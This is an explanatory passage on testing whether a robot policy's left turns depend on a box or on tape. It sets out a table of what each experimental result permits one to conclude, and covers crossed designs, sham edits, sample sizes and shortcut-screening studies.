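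*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) traces conflicts between faithfulness tests to differences in which inputs they compare, how they score each comparison, and how they combine the scores. A researcher should therefore pick a test that matches the claim. For "the robot turned left because of the box", the test should check whether the method finds objects whose removal changes whether the robot turns left, rather than whether the method does well on average across benchmarks.

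### What each result allows one to conclude

The table applies to scenes like those in the test. "Effect" means the drop in the left-turn rate. For experiments that used edited images, it means that drop minus the drop caused by a sham edit.

| Result | Permitted conclusion |
|---|---|
| A map highlights the box, or a generated scene omits it, but nobody has tested the action | The box is a candidate worth testing |
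| Erasing box and tape together has a large effect, but nobody has varied them separately | The robot uses something in the erased area |
| Removing the box has an effect clearly above 0.10, with and without the tape | The robot often turns left because of the box |
| The box's interval lies within ±0.10 with and without the tape, and the tape's effect is clearly above 0.10 | The robot turns left because of the tape, and the box itself has a negligible effect |
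| Removing either one has little effect, but removing both has a large one | Either one is enough to make the robot turn left |
| The interval includes both zero and 0.10 | The experiment is too small to decide |
| The interval is above zero but includes 0.10 | The box has some effect, which may or may not be large enough to matter |
| A sham edit changes the rate as much as the real one | The change gives no evidence that the box matters |
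| The box had the largest effect of many objects in the same scenes | The box is a strong candidate, to be tested on new scenes |
| The map stays the same when the weights are scrambled | The map is no evidence about this robot, though tests of its actions still count |

A claim about how the robot completes its journey needs a further test in which the robot keeps driving, because it may correct its first turn in response to a later camera image.

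### Without a simulator

In a real warehouse, the researcher can carry out the crossed design by hand. They mark positions on the floor, arrange the box and the tape in all four combinations, and run the trials in random order so that changes in daylight or battery charge don't bias the comparison.

This takes time, and showing that an effect is negligible takes many more scenes than showing that it is large. If agent A's true rates were as above, 20 scenes would typically give 0.55 ± 0.24, which is enough to show an effect well above 0.10. Agent B would need more than 100 scenes to bring the whole interval below 0.10.

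*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a real robot with a similar problem. The robot had to pull a book from a shelf either horizontally or vertically, depending on whether another book lay on top. In training, each motion usually occurred with a particular background colour. When researchers tested the robot with the colour usually paired with horizontal pulls, it often pulled horizontally even when this made the upper book fall. It succeeded 44% of the time. After they rebalanced the training data, its success rate rose to 84%.

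The improvement suggests that the link between colour and motion in the training data caused many of the failures. But the tests used only one background, so they didn't directly measure how much the colour influenced the original policy. The researchers could have measured this by changing the background behind the same arrangements of books.

If the researcher has only recorded video, they can erase the box, the tape or both from each image and make matching sham edits. They can compute the paired intervals as before, but the result concerns only the robot's output for a single moment.

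They can also search the recordings for natural exceptions, such as tape with no box nearby. *UNMASK* (2026) uses this idea to screen text classifiers for shortcuts. It selects examples that contain a suspicious cue but whose correct label differs from the one that usually accompanies it, and checks whether the model predicts that usual label more often than it does for examples without the cue. If the robot nearly always turns left at tape without a box, it may well be using the tape. But places with leftover tape may also be narrower or busier than others, so this comparison can suggest a proxy cue but can't show that the tape itself causes the turns.
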